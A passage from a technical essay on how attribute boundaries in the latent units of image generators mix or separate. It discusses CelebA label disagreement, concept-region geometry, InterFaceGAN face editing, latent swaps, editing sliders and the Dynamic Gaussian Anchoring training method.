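| Codes at which neither colour reaches a 90% chance | 52% | 7% |
| Information about the colour (at most 1 bit) | 0.49 bits | 0.91 bits |
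| Disentanglement score | 1 | 1 |

The disentanglement score is 1 in both cases because the unit helps to predict colour and no other factor. The unit also gets a perfect result on Suter and colleagues' causal test, because changing the object's size or shape doesn't change the unit's average. It also meets Marconato and colleagues' conditions for alignment, which allow noise as long as the average rises or falls steadily with the factor. Of these measures, only informativeness and the mutual information gap differ between the cases. The accuracy of the best guess falls from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent, and the gap falls from 0.91 to 0.49 if no other unit carries information about colour.

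However, informativeness describes the whole code. If a second unit carried colour with independent noise, a predictor could average the two units. This would reduce its error rate at σ = 1 from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent without making either unit easier to read.

The perfect score is a limiting case. In an encoder without randomness, a unit that depends only on object colour has exactly one value for each hue in Shapes3D. Its values for "red" can vary only if "red" covers several hues or if the encoder adds noise, as a VAE's does. If they vary because of the object's size, the unit is entangled and the disentanglement score should fall as well.

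A boundary's position also depends on how common each attribute is. If blue objects were four times as common as red ones, the boundary would move from 0 to 0.69 when σ is 1, but only to 0.17 when σ is 0.5. Someone who learned to read an overlapping unit on one collection of images may therefore misread it on another.

### Why codes for different attributes mix

Some factors, such as brightness and age, vary continuously. If a dataset contains faces of every age, the codes just on either side of any cutoff for "young" are close together even in a perfect unit, so the slightest noise mixes them. Training can't change which ages occur in the dataset, and if it pushes the codes apart at the cutoff, two faces of almost the same age get very different codes.

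People may also disagree on the label. A unit could record each person's age exactly, but if annotators use different age cutoffs for "young", some people between those cutoffs will be labeled "young" and others of the same age will not. A clearer definition or several annotators per image would help. Training alone wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because a model that fits one set of labels perfectly has only learned the cutoff used by one group of annotators.

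A third cause is the encoder. Red and blue are easy to tell apart in the pixels, so if a unit mixes them, the encoder has lost the distinction. One way to check is to compare a classifier that receives the image with one that receives only the unit. If the first is much more accurate, the encoder is the cause. Training can remove this kind of overlap, which is the kind that Jun and colleagues' training method, Dynamic Gaussian Anchoring, is best suited to reduce.

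Finally, one attribute may occupy several scattered patches of a unit's range. In the shuffled size unit from Marconato and colleagues' argument, if sizes 1 to 4 count as small, the unit's values from 1 to 8 stand for small, small, large, large, small, large, small and large. No value is ambiguous, but there are five boundaries, and the best single cut classifies only six of the eight sizes correctly. Hue is also split in a scalar unit that runs from 0 to 360 degrees, because red occupies both ends. Training can remove scattered patches if the unit has room for a better arrangement, such as a second number for hue.

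### How far people agree on the labels

CelebA's yes-or-no labels don't record how hard each decision was. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators independently label 1,000 randomly chosen images for all 40 attributes, looking only at the cropped face. The annotators agreed on at least 95 per cent of the images for only 12 of the 40.

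Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels for consistency. The collection contains many photographs that are copies of others with different brightness or other edits, and they found 5,068 such pairs using a face-recognition network and manual inspection. The labels within each pair should be identical. The last column gives the number of contradictions divided by the number expected from random labelling.

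| Attribute | Images on which the two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with contradictory CelebA labels (of 5,068) | Contradictions relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.01 |
| Gray Hair | 37 | 49 | 0.10 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.08 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.10 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.19 |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.43 |
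| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.14 |

All three disagreements about eyeglasses concerned glasses pushed up onto the head. For high cheekbones and pointy noses, the annotators agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

Raw agreement makes rare attributes look clearer than they are. About 5 per cent of the duplicate photographs have the label Gray Hair, and two people who assigned that label at random, at that rate, would disagree on only about 100 images in 1,000. The annotators actually disagreed on 37, more than a third of that number. For Young, random labelling at CelebA's rate would produce about 385 disagreements, and the actual 169 are 44 per cent of that. By this measure, grey hair is only a little clearer than youth, although the annotators agreed on 96 per cent of images for grey hair and 83 per cent for youth.

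The two annotators could not agree at all on High Cheekbones, but CelebA's labels for it contradict each other on duplicate images only a seventh as often as they would by chance. The labelling company apparently followed a fairly stable but unpublished rule that other people do not share. A model trained on those labels could learn a clear boundary that few users would recognise.

Better definitions can remove some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues wrote detailed rules for Mouth Slightly Open, including what to do when a straw or cigarette parts the lips, and added a third value for images where the mouth is hidden. They estimated that 21 per cent of the original "false" labels were wrong by the new standard, but only 1.6 per cent of the "true" ones. The new rules moved the boundary considerably, raising the share of open mouths from 48 to 63 per cent after correction.

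Four networks were each trained once on the old labels and once on the new ones. Each was about 94 per cent accurate when trained and tested on the old labels and about 95 per cent on the new ones, but accuracy fell to 85 or 86 per cent when a network trained on one set was tested on the other. High accuracy on the old labels had therefore hidden that the networks trained on them learned a somewhat different attribute from the one the label names.

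Replacing human annotators with a model doesn't settle where an attribute's boundary belongs. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) asked LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, a yes-or-no question about each attribute. On 1,000 CelebA images, its answers matched the original labels 970 times for Eyeglasses, 871 times for Young and 591 times for Attractive. For Pale Skin they matched only 226 times, far worse than guessing. CelebA marks roughly one face in twenty as pale, so nearly all the mismatches must be faces that only the model called pale, and it evidently drew the boundary in a very different place. When two reviewers looked at the 774 disputed images, they agreed with the model on 406 and with CelebA on 368.

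### Classifier scores near the threshold

A classifier for one attribute resembles a scalar unit because it reduces an image to a score and applies a threshold. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used such scores to find which attributes have many images close to the threshold. They trained diffusion models and a GAN on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs, without giving the generators any labels. They then used a separately trained classifier to label 10,000 generated images and a set of real ones, and compared how often each attribute appeared in the two sets.

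One study divided attributes by how densely the real images' scores cluster at the threshold. Attributes with a density above 0.01 count as "spectrum-based", including Young, Smiling, Attractive and all the labels for face or nose shape. The others include Eyeglasses, Male, Bald and Gray Hair. With the large diffusion model on CelebA, the frequency of spectrum-based attributes differed between real and generated images by an average of at least 3.25 percentage points, compared with 0.71 for the others. The figures for clothing were 4.73 and 0.98.

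Their explanation is a short calculation. If generation moves every score up by a small amount δ, the images that cross a threshold *t* are those whose original scores lay just below it:

$$\text{change in frequency}=\int_{t-\delta}^{t} f(x)\,dx\;\approx\;\delta\, f(t)$$

where *f* is the density of the scores. In the red and blue example, moving every code up by 0.1 raises the share of objects read as red by 2.4 percentage points when σ is 1, and by 1.1 points when σ is 0.5. A crowded boundary thus turns a small error in the generator into a visible change in the statistics, even if no single picture looks different.

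The density at the threshold is a less direct measure of subjectivity. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.01 to match the audit by Wu and colleagues, so some of the agreement between the two groupings is by design. Even so, Mouth Slightly Open and No Beard count as spectrum-based, although people label them consistently. Pale Skin doesn't count as spectrum-based, although Wu's annotators disagreed on 237 of 1,000 images. Using a second classifier moved three attributes, including Blond Hair, into the spectrum-based group. This isn't surprising, because stretching all of a classifier's scores by a factor of two would halve every density without changing any labels.

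Rarity may matter too. Thirteen of the fourteen attributes outside the spectrum-based group appear in fewer than one in six of Wu and colleagues' duplicate photographs, compared with three of the twenty-two inside it. If few faces are bald, few will have scores near the threshold for baldness, however gradually people lose their hair. A rare attribute's frequency also has less room to fall. Male, the exception, is common and still has few scores near the threshold, so rarity can't explain the whole pattern. But rarity does make a low density of scores near the threshold weak evidence that an attribute has a natural gap.

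### What shape an attribute has

So far a boundary has been a cut on a line, but units can also be vectors. Researchers have three accounts of the region an attribute occupies in a vector unit's space: one side of a hyperplane, a convex region, or a region of any shape. On a scalar unit, these are, respectively, everything beyond a single cut, a single interval, and any collection of intervals.

The first account underlies *concept activation vectors*. A researcher collects images with and without a concept, feeds them to a network, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting codes *h*. The concept is present where

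$$w\cdot h + b > 0$$

and the vector *w*, which is perpendicular to the boundary, points in the direction in which the concept becomes more pronounced. The face-editing method InterFaceGAN measures its boundaries in this way.

A single hyperplane can separate "young" from "not young" because age is ordered and everyone below a threshold counts as young. It works less well for colour names. On a scalar hue unit, green lies between other colours, so isolating it takes two thresholds. If the unit encodes hue with two numbers instead, hues lie on a circle and a straight line can cut off any arc of it. But if the unit also represents how vivid a colour is, greens fill a wedge that narrows towards grey at the centre. A single line that keeps the vivid greens on one side then either excludes the dull greens or includes some neighbouring colours.

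The second account comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of *conceptual spaces* describes concepts geometrically. Dimensions such as hue and brightness form domains, objects are points, and distances represent dissimilarity. *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández-Conde, 2016) summarises the theory as holding that natural properties are convex regions of a domain and typically correspond to adjectives. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) explains that convexity means any point between two instances of a concept is also an instance. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them must be red too.

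The best evidence that categories are convex comes from colour. Jäger (2009), in *Natural color categories are convex sets*, analysed data from the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of many languages name colours. The data supported the hypothesis that colour categories in all languages are convex when plotted in CIELab, a colour space designed to reflect perceived differences. Jäger first reduced the naming data to a small set of dominant features, which may have smoothed away some irregular boundaries.

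Convexity often follows from prototypes. If each colour name has a best example, and each shade takes the name of the nearest one, the regions are convex under ordinary straight-line distance. The red and blue curves fit this pattern, since 0 is halfway between the two centres, but "young" does not. Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, says that age, length and weight have no prototypes, so the nearest-prototype rule can't divide them, but that the adjectives for them still pick out convex regions. This is plausible for "young", since if people of 20 and 30 are both young, so is someone of 25.

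Hernández-Conde objects that convexity in colour does not guarantee convexity in other domains, and that some distance measures produce non-convex regions. Gärdenfors accepts both points but replies that convexity was always a prediction to test in each domain. It should also be tested for each latent unit, because it depends on how the encoder arranges the factor. Red, for example, is convex in colour space but splits into two pieces on a scalar hue unit. A split attribute may therefore indicate a poorly arranged unit rather than an unnatural concept.

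There is some evidence that concepts occupy coherent regions in trained networks. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cites earlier work that found convex concept regions across many kinds of data and models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which examines the vision model DINO, suggests a possible architectural reason. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of vectors, with weights that sum to 1, and all such averages lie in a convex region. This makes convexity plausible, but it doesn't show that the codes of one concept fill a region free of other concepts' codes.

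*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) compared activations inside the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion for ten words, including horse, pony, donkey and castle. It placed each word in the same fifty prompts, and the activations for each word formed a compact cluster. This result fits all three accounts, because a compact cluster could lie on one side of a hyperplane or inside a region of any other shape.

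Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue for the third account with an example. A network learns to tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart, and gives each animal its own cluster. The task does not require the clusters for the two striped animals to be next to each other. If tigers and zebras end up at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no straight line separates striped animals from plain ones. The clusters still do not mix, so striped and plain animals can still be told apart.

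Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore ask only that nearby codes, in parts of the space where examples are common, agree on whether the concept is present. For *N* examples with the concept, whose codes are $h_n^+$, and *N* without it, whose codes are $h_n^-$, they define a density

$$\rho(h)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_n^{+})-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_n^{-})$$

where κ is a function that grows as two points get closer. The density is positive where examples of the concept predominate. It is near zero in two different situations: where both kinds of example are equally common, as at the midpoint between red and blue, and where there are no examples at all. A reader of the unit should treat these differently, since one value is ambiguous and the other has no evidence behind it. To draw the region in practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which can learn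 curved and disconnected boundaries from the examples closest to them.

They compared this classifier with a linear one on networks trained to recognise digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in the later layers. They also compared two ways to summarise how each class relates to each concept. On the bird data, the share of a class that falls inside the region correlated at 0.86 with the true share, while the usual score based on concept activation vectors correlated at 0.52. This second comparison favours regions by design, because the older score measures how a prediction responds to a small step along *w* and does not estimate a share.

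Regions that can take any shape can easily represent colour names, including a red that occupies both ends of a scale. For "young", the extra freedom is mostly a risk, because a flexible boundary could separate out a small "not young" area among the young faces where an annotator made a few mistakes. A single cut has to average over such mistakes. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear classifier in their own study of prostate cancer grades, which are ordered as ages are, and found it 90 to 100 per cent accurate.

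The claim that an attribute occupies a region of a unit's values predicts very little if the region can have any shape, because almost any concept that a network distinguishes will have such a region. A convex attribute, which occupies a single interval, is much easier for a person with a slider to use, because red will not come back once the slider has moved through it. It is sensible to try a single threshold first, then an interval, and to accept scattered patches only if they classify new images much better. If they do, the concept is present in the network, but the unit is a poor way for a person to read it.

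### Sharp boundaries on vague concepts

A unit with widely separated codes for "young" and "not young" would have no ambiguous values, but it may still misrepresent the concept, because people disagree about where youth ends. If such a unit perfectly reproduced the labels of the first of Wu and colleagues' annotators, it would differ from the second annotator's labels on 169 of 1,000 faces. That is about as often as the badly overlapping colour unit misleads its reader. Readers of the colour unit can at least treat values near 0 as unreliable, whereas the age unit would give clear-cut values even for the faces people disagree about.

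People often draw exact lines across a continuum, such as legal age limits, and nobody takes these for natural gaps. Anyone who asks a generator for a young face has to choose some value. Lips also part gradually, but the work on the Mouth Slightly Open attribute suggests that a conventional boundary is harmless once people have written it down.

An overlapping unit does not represent vagueness faithfully either. A 60 per cent chance of red may come entirely from noise in the encoder, even though every viewer would call the object red without hesitation. Vagueness concerns how far a concept applies to a thing whose properties are fully known. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* allows for this with fuzzy concepts, which assign each point a degree of membership instead of a yes or no. For "young", the degree at each age could be the share of people who would use the word. That share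 would change gradually with age even if the unit recorded age without error.

Sharp boundaries are most objectionable when training builds them into the codes. If a unit's value rises steadily with the age of the face, users can set a cutoff at 30 or 40, or use a gradual transition, without retraining the model. If training has instead pulled the faces into two tight clusters, much of the age order within each cluster may be lost, and moving the cutoff can't recover it. The loss would be slight for eyeglasses, because few faces fall between wearing them and not wearing them.

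Object colour in Shapes3D falls between these cases. Hue is continuous, but the dataset has only ten hues, so an encoder can keep them all well separated without distorting anything in the images. The label, rather than the spacing of the codes, should then specify which hues count as red.

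## Generating and editing images across a boundary

Someone who misreads an ambiguous value is wrong about one image. Someone who generates from an ambiguous value may get the wrong image altogether. The argument that ambiguous boundaries make a unit unreliable runs as follows:

1. A user who wants a blue object picks a region of the object-colour unit because the codes of blue objects lie there.
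2. The region also contains codes of red objects.
3. The generator gives each object the colour that its code carries.
4. Some of the objects generated from the region are therefore red.

The conclusion follows, but "some" could mean one in three or one in ten thousand, depending on how many red codes the region contains.

How well premise 3 holds also depends on the model. In the earlier example of two overlapping curves, with blue centred at −1 and red at +1, an image with the value 0.2 has a 60 per cent chance of being red when σ is 1. A perfectly trained diffusion model given that value would therefore generate a red object 60 per cent of the time. A decoder that returns a single picture for each code and minimises squared error would return the average, a purple that matches neither group. A diffusion model whose output doesn't depend on its code can generate red objects from blue codes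 even when the unit's two curves don't overlap, so wrong colours alone don't prove that the codes are mixed.

### Red objects from EncDiff's blue region

Jun and colleagues plotted EncDiff's object-colour unit for many images, then generated new images from values sampled in the plot's blue and red regions. Each region produced some objects of the other colour. In the same plot for their own model, whose training pulls codes toward cluster centres, each region produced only its own colour. The disentanglement score would not have predicted this difference, since EncDiff has the higher average score on both Shapes3D and MPI3D.

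Jun and colleagues made the plot by using a method called PaCMAP to reduce the unit's 32 numbers to two. This kind of projection is meant to keep neighbours together, but it can place two codes side by side that are far apart in the full space. A red code that the plot places among blue ones would still generate a red object, even if it lies among other red codes in the unit. The generated pictures therefore can't show whether the overlap is in the unit or only in the plot. Jun and colleagues also don't explain how they turned a position in the plot back into 32 numbers. They may have used the codes of real images whose points fell inside the region.

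According to the supplement by Jun and colleagues, their encoder computes a single number for each unit before expanding it to 32 numbers, as EncDiff's does. A histogram of that number for each colour could have shown how far red and blue overlap without any projection. For Jun and colleagues' own model, the histogram would describe the codes before training shifts them toward the cluster centres.

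Measuring how often codes sampled from a region produce the intended attribute would settle the matter. One could mark out the blue region using half of the images, draw 1,000 codes from it, combine each with the other units of a randomly chosen image, and count how many generated objects are blue. With 1,000 draws, an error rate of 5 per cent would be measured to within about 1.4 percentage points. As a control, one would regenerate images from their unaltered codes to measure how often the generator gets the colour wrong even with the right code. Neither the paper nor the supplement reports such a rate. The supplement adds plots for all six Shapes3D factors, more edited images and several further disentanglement scores.

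The count would also have to cover several training runs. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* reports ten runs of EncDiff's design on Shapes3D with ten units. The average disentanglement score was 0.828 (standard deviation 0.099), well below the 0.969 that Yang and colleagues reported with twenty units. In a smaller diffusion model trained 25 times, runs that ended with similar image quality differed widely in disentanglement. A plot of one unit from one EncDiff model may therefore come from a run with unusually poor disentanglement, and readers could not tell this from the image quality.

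### What it costs to stay away from the boundary

Users can sample only where one attribute clearly dominates, which avoids ambiguous values without retraining. In the two-curve example with σ = 1, a user who wants red objects could draw codes only above some cut-off, in proportion to how common they are in the data.

| Cut-off | Wrong colour | Share of all codes used | Share of red codes used |
|---|---|---|---|
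| 0 | 15.9% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 38% | 69% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 26% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 2.3% | 18% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 8% | 16% |

Sampling only above +1 cuts errors from 15.9 to 4.4 per cent, but it uses just 26 per cent of the codes. When σ is 0.5, a cut-off at 0 gives 2.3 per cent wrong colours and keeps nearly all the red codes. To match that error rate in the overlapping unit, the user must discard two thirds of the red codes.

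Whether this matters depends on why the red codes differ from one another. If they differ only because of encoder noise, the user loses nothing, since the discarded codes would have produced the same reds as the rest. If the unit also encodes shade, with purplish reds closer to blue, a strict cut-off removes the purplish reds from everything the user generates.

The cut-off also depends on the data. If blue objects are four times as common as red ones, sampling above +1 gives the wrong colour 15 per cent of the time, almost as often as a cut-off at 0 did before. A slider leaves less room for error than a region because it picks one value. With equal numbers of red and blue objects, a slider set to exactly +1, the centre of the red codes, still produces a blue object 12 per cent of the time.

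### Linear boundaries in a face generator

Researchers found the same trade-off in GANs that generate faces. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) looked for attribute boundaries in generators trained on photographs without attribute labels. They called their method InterFaceGAN and assumed that a hyperplane separates the latent codes of faces with an attribute from those of faces without it.

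Shen and colleagues began with ProGAN, whose codes consist of 512 numbers drawn from standard normal distributions. They generated 500,000 faces and used a network trained on CelebA's labels to score each one for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The network also located the eyes, nose and mouth, which showed which way the head was facing. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier on the codes of 70 per cent of these. They left out faces with intermediate scores because the scoring network could be wrong about ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people.

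| Classification accuracy | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out faces with extreme scores | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| The 480,000 faces between the extremes | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The upper row, where the boundaries look clean, covers only the clearest 4 per cent of faces. For the rest, the classifier's result for age differed from the scoring network's in a quarter of cases. Some of those differences may be errors of the scoring network rather than of the boundary, and the table doesn't distinguish the two.

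Crowding near the boundary is unavoidable because of how the codes are distributed. If *n* is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the signed distance of a code *z* from the boundary is $n^\top z$. For random ProGAN codes, this distance follows a standard normal distribution, so 38 per cent of codes lie within half a unit of the boundary. The distribution is the same in every direction, so choosing another direction would not reduce the crowding. StyleGAN, a later generator, converts its codes into a second space, where they need not be normally distributed. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *InterFaceGAN* that linear boundaries separated the attributes better in this second space.

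To edit a face, InterFaceGAN moves its code along the direction for the attribute:

$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$

A positive α strengthens the attribute and a negative one weakens it. A code at −0.8 on the age direction crosses the boundary when α exceeds 0.8, but an α just above that leaves it among the most ambiguous faces. If the scores followed distance exactly, the 10,000 clearest old faces would start at about +2.05, so reaching them would take an α of about 2.85.

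Shen and colleagues found that edits near the boundary worked well, but that beyond a distance of about 5 the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from the boundary, so the generator had almost no training there. The researchers later attributed the failure of long edits to their assumption that attributes change along straight lines, and suggested non-linear methods.

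### Holding a second attribute fixed

Directions for different attributes can also overlap. In ProGAN, the cosine between the age and gender directions was 0.49, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Moving a code 3 units toward "old" therefore also moved it 1.47 units toward "male". Shen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which older people are more often men and more often wear glasses. Their remedy removes from one direction its component along the other:

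$$n_1-(n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

If $n_1$ is the age direction and $n_2$ is the gender direction, a step of 3 along the new direction raises the age distance by 2.28 and leaves the gender distance unchanged. In the example images, a woman who turned into a man as she aged along the original direction stays a woman when aged along the new one.

The projection assumes that perpendicular directions have separate effects. In StyleGAN's second space, the age direction was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet moving along the age direction still added eyeglasses to the face. Side effects can also be stronger one way than the other, which a cosine cannot show because it is symmetric. When Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 generated faces and scored them again, adding eyeglasses in ProGAN raised the age score considerably, but raising the age barely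 affected the eyeglasses score.

Later face editors look for perpendicular effects in the image instead of perpendicular directions in the code. In *MD-Face*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the generator's derivatives to calculate how a small step along each direction would change the image. During training, they align each learned direction's effect with that of a boundary vector for its attribute, and push it to be perpendicular to the effects of the other boundary vectors. They call the method label-free, but it starts from pre-trained boundary vectors, and in InterFaceGAN such vectors come from a network trained on labels. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) notes that directions for different attributes are often not perpendicular. It replaces fixed directions with a separate network, trained to compute the edited code from the image and the requested attribute.

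### Wrong attribute or wrong factor

An edit can fail to produce the attribute the user asked for, or it can produce that attribute but also change something else. If a user asks for a blue object and gets a red one, the boundary within the colour unit is mixed. If the object turns blue but also grows, the colour unit is entangled with size. Projection helps only with the second problem. It does not, for example, separate young from old within the age direction.

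Cui and colleagues use separate scores for the requested change (attribute accuracy) and for how much the face remains the same person (identity score). Higher is better for both.

| Generator and edit | Method | Attribute accuracy | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, average of age, gender and smile | InterFaceGAN | 0.742 | 0.713 |
| | MD-Face | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| StyleGAN, average of age, gender and smile | InterFaceGAN | 0.797 | 0.594 |
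| | MD-Face | 0.811 | 0.844 |
| StyleGAN, age only | InterFaceGAN | 0.776 | 0.632 |
| | MD-Face | 0.714 | 0.835 |

On StyleGAN, the two methods have nearly equal attribute accuracy, so almost all of the progress since 2020 is in preserving the rest of the face. For age, the newer method is worse at making the requested change. This is a reason to be careful with the identity score, because a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score.

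Identity is also an incomplete measure of side effects. Cui and colleagues show faces that lost their glasses when an editor made them younger, and one whose beard thinned when the editor made it smile. A face-recognition network might still match these faces to the same person. It might also score a change that the user requested as a loss of identity. Shen and colleagues measured identity loss in ProGAN on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.61 for gender edits and 0.24 for smiles, but some loss is hard to avoid when changing a person's apparent gender.

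### Swapping one unit between two images

A common way to test a unit is to encode a source image and a target image, replace the unit's value in the source's code with its value in the target's, and generate an image from the result. If the unit represents wall colour, the new image should have the target's wall colour and match the source in everything else. Jun and colleagues call this *latent interchange*. Jung and colleagues repeat it for every unit, with one target and six source images. On Shapes3D, their system had a unit for each of the six factors, and swapping some of the remaining units changed nothing.

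The swap can reveal that an edit missed the attribute, if the new wall has the wrong colour, or that it disturbed another factor, if the object changes shape. But because the swap copies an exact value, it doesn't test whether a person could choose a region that gives only one colour. Suppose the codes of red and blue objects alternate in narrow bands. Copying a red object's exact code will always produce a red object, so the unit passes, but a person who picks a range of values will get both colours. The swap produces the wrong colour only if red and blue objects share the same values.

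This may explain why EncDiff can do well in Yang and colleagues' swapped images but badly in Jun and colleagues' region samples. If both sets of pictures are typical, the unit contains the colour information, and the mixing comes either from how the codes are arranged or from the two-dimensional plot. Running both tests on the same trained model would help identify the cause.

Most papers that report swaps show only a few example images. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) transfers wall hue and object shape between images in this way, and describes the results as qualitative evidence. Success rates can also be measured, as Jung and colleagues did for artistic style. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) adds glasses to faces and removes them, checks the result with a classifier trained on real photographs, and separately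 measures whether the person is still recognisable.

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, turned the procedure into a benchmark for video and audio. After each swap, a classifier or a vision-language model detects which factors changed and which stayed the same, and the results are combined in a weighted average. A companion test replaces the unit with a random draw. One existing model scored 0.69 for swaps and 0.67 for random draws when people matched units to factors by hand, and 0.70 and 0.71 when a program did the matching.

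A random draw has no intended attribute, so this companion test can't count wrong colours. Restricting the draws to a region that someone has named "blue" would provide the measurement missing from Jun and colleagues' comparison. The judge would then need its own boundary for blue. Such boundaries are easy to set in advance for the ten hues of Shapes3D, but for an attribute like pale skin, where a vision-language model's labels differed from CelebA's on most faces, the result would depend heavily on the judge.

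### The space between two attributes

Editing an existing image often means moving its code gradually from one attribute to another, and the codes in between may be unlike any the decoder was trained on. Ge, Xu and colleagues give an example in *Encouraging Disentangled and Convex Representation with Controllable Interpolation Regularization*, using a model of coloured letters that reserves 20 of its 100 numbers for the background colour. They blended the background codes of two images and left the other 80 numbers unchanged. The blended code fell outside the area that real backgrounds occupy, and the resulting picture had a different letter size and a damaged letter. Editing only the background unit therefore changed other factors, although that unit might have looked perfectly disentangled on real images.

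Ge and colleagues' remedy is to train the system on such blends. During training, the system blends one attribute's part of the code, generates the picture and encodes it again, with a penalty for any change in the other parts. They added this to three existing models and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each blended image was high quality. The average estimate rose from 12 to 60 per cent for a face editor, from 18 to 33 per cent for a model that translates between cats and dogs, and from 13 to 40 per cent for the letters. The researchers picked the classifier's low-quality training examples by hand, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

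These results suggest a risk in separating attributes. A wide gap between red and blue makes it easy to sample either colour, but a slider from one to the other has to cross the gap. So far there is little sign of this problem in Jun and colleagues' model, which moves codes only a small part of the way toward the cluster centres. When they blended the codes of two faces or two cars, hair, skin and car colour changed smoothly. Those are selected pictures, though, and no one has compared such transitions with and without the separation.

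### Sliders in diffusion editors

Many current image editors take an instruction in words, such as "make the hair blonde", and add a slider for its strength. The slider usually controls something other than a latent unit. In *SliderEdit* (2025), it scales a small set of weights added to the diffusion network. Such a slider still serves the same purpose for the user as a latent unit, and it has similar faults. *SliderEdit* reports that many earlier sliders mixed attributes or got worse when users combined several edits. *SAEdit* (2025) uses something closer to a latent unit. It rewrites the embedding of a text prompt as many sparse features, searches them for directions that change one attribute, and applies a direction to a chosen word, so the edit can target one thing in the scene.

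Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *SliderEdit++*, built a benchmark, SlideBench, to examine what happens between the ends of a slider. It has 285 editing tasks in 57 categories, including lighting, ageing and crowd density. Vision-language models compare neighbouring images to judge whether the edit keeps getting stronger. Smoothness has a separate score, based on the distance $d_t$ between each image and the next according to an image-recognition network:

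$$U = e^{-\operatorname{std}(d_1,\dots,d_{T-1})}$$

If four steps each change the image by 0.1, the score is 1. If three steps change nothing and the fourth changes it by 0.4, the score falls only to 0.84, so a slider that jumps abruptly can still get a fairly high score. Multiplying by the strength of the finished edit prevents a slider that does nothing from scoring well.

Existing sliders often jumped. In one example, hair kept its colour over much of the range and then changed suddenly. Zarei and colleagues attribute this to training that supervised only the two ends of the slider, full edit and no edit. Their method also picks two slider positions at random and trains the output halfway between them to be close to the average of the two outputs, both in the diffusion network's predictions and in the features of the image-recognition network. To keep several sliders from interfering with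 one another, it pushes their effects on the diffusion network's predictions to be perpendicular, much as InterFaceGAN does with directions in the code. Its overall score on SlideBench was 18.5 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method.

This smoothness conflicts with the separation that Jun and colleagues want. A colour unit with two tight clusters would keep an object red along most of the slider and then turn it blue in one step, which SlideBench would penalise. The sudden change is harmless to someone who only wants a blue object, and it makes almost every position on the slider safe to use. But someone choosing a shade of hair or the age of a face needs the positions in between, so the ambiguous middle has to remain part of the range.

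## Training methods that sharpen attribute boundaries

Avoiding ambiguous values leaves part of a unit's range unused. Training can instead arrange the codes so that few fall between two attributes. The methods that attempt this receive no attribute labels, so they need another way to locate the boundaries between attributes.

### Dynamic Gaussian Anchoring

Jun and colleagues start from a model much like EncDiff, in which a diffusion network receives its units through cross-attention. Their method, Dynamic Gaussian Anchoring (DyGA), finds clusters among the codes of each unit. It then moves every code slightly toward the centre of its cluster before the diffusion network receives it. DyGA recomputes the clusters after every epoch (one pass through the training images), or after every fifth epoch on the small Cars3D dataset:

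1. Fit a *Gaussian mixture*, a set of bell-shaped clusters that each have a centre, a spread and a weight. The fitting alternates between estimating how probably each code belongs to each cluster and re-estimating the clusters from those probabilities. Describing a cluster's full spread in 32 dimensions would take 528 numbers, so the procedure keeps only the directions in which the cluster varies most and uses one shared value for the rest.
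2. Split loose clusters. If the codes in a cluster lie more than 0.5 from its centre on average, divide it in two. Some other clusters split arbitrarily, which helps the fitting escape a poor solution.
3. Drop clusters that contain very few codes.
4. Refit the clusters that remain.

Users don't have to specify the number of clusters, but the threshold of 0.5 affects it. In the earlier example, blue codes are centred at −1 and red codes at +1. If σ is 0.5, a single cluster covering both colours has an average distance of 1.01 and splits, while a cluster for one colour has an average distance of 0.40 and stays whole. If σ is 1, each colour's cluster has an average distance of 0.80, so DyGA would split it further. A cluster is a group of similar codes and may not match an attribute.

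During the next epoch, each code *c* moves toward the mean *μ* of its most probable cluster:

$$\tilde c = c+\delta(\mu-c),\qquad \delta = 0.1\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big|\frac{c_j-\mu_j}{c_j}\Big|\Big)$$

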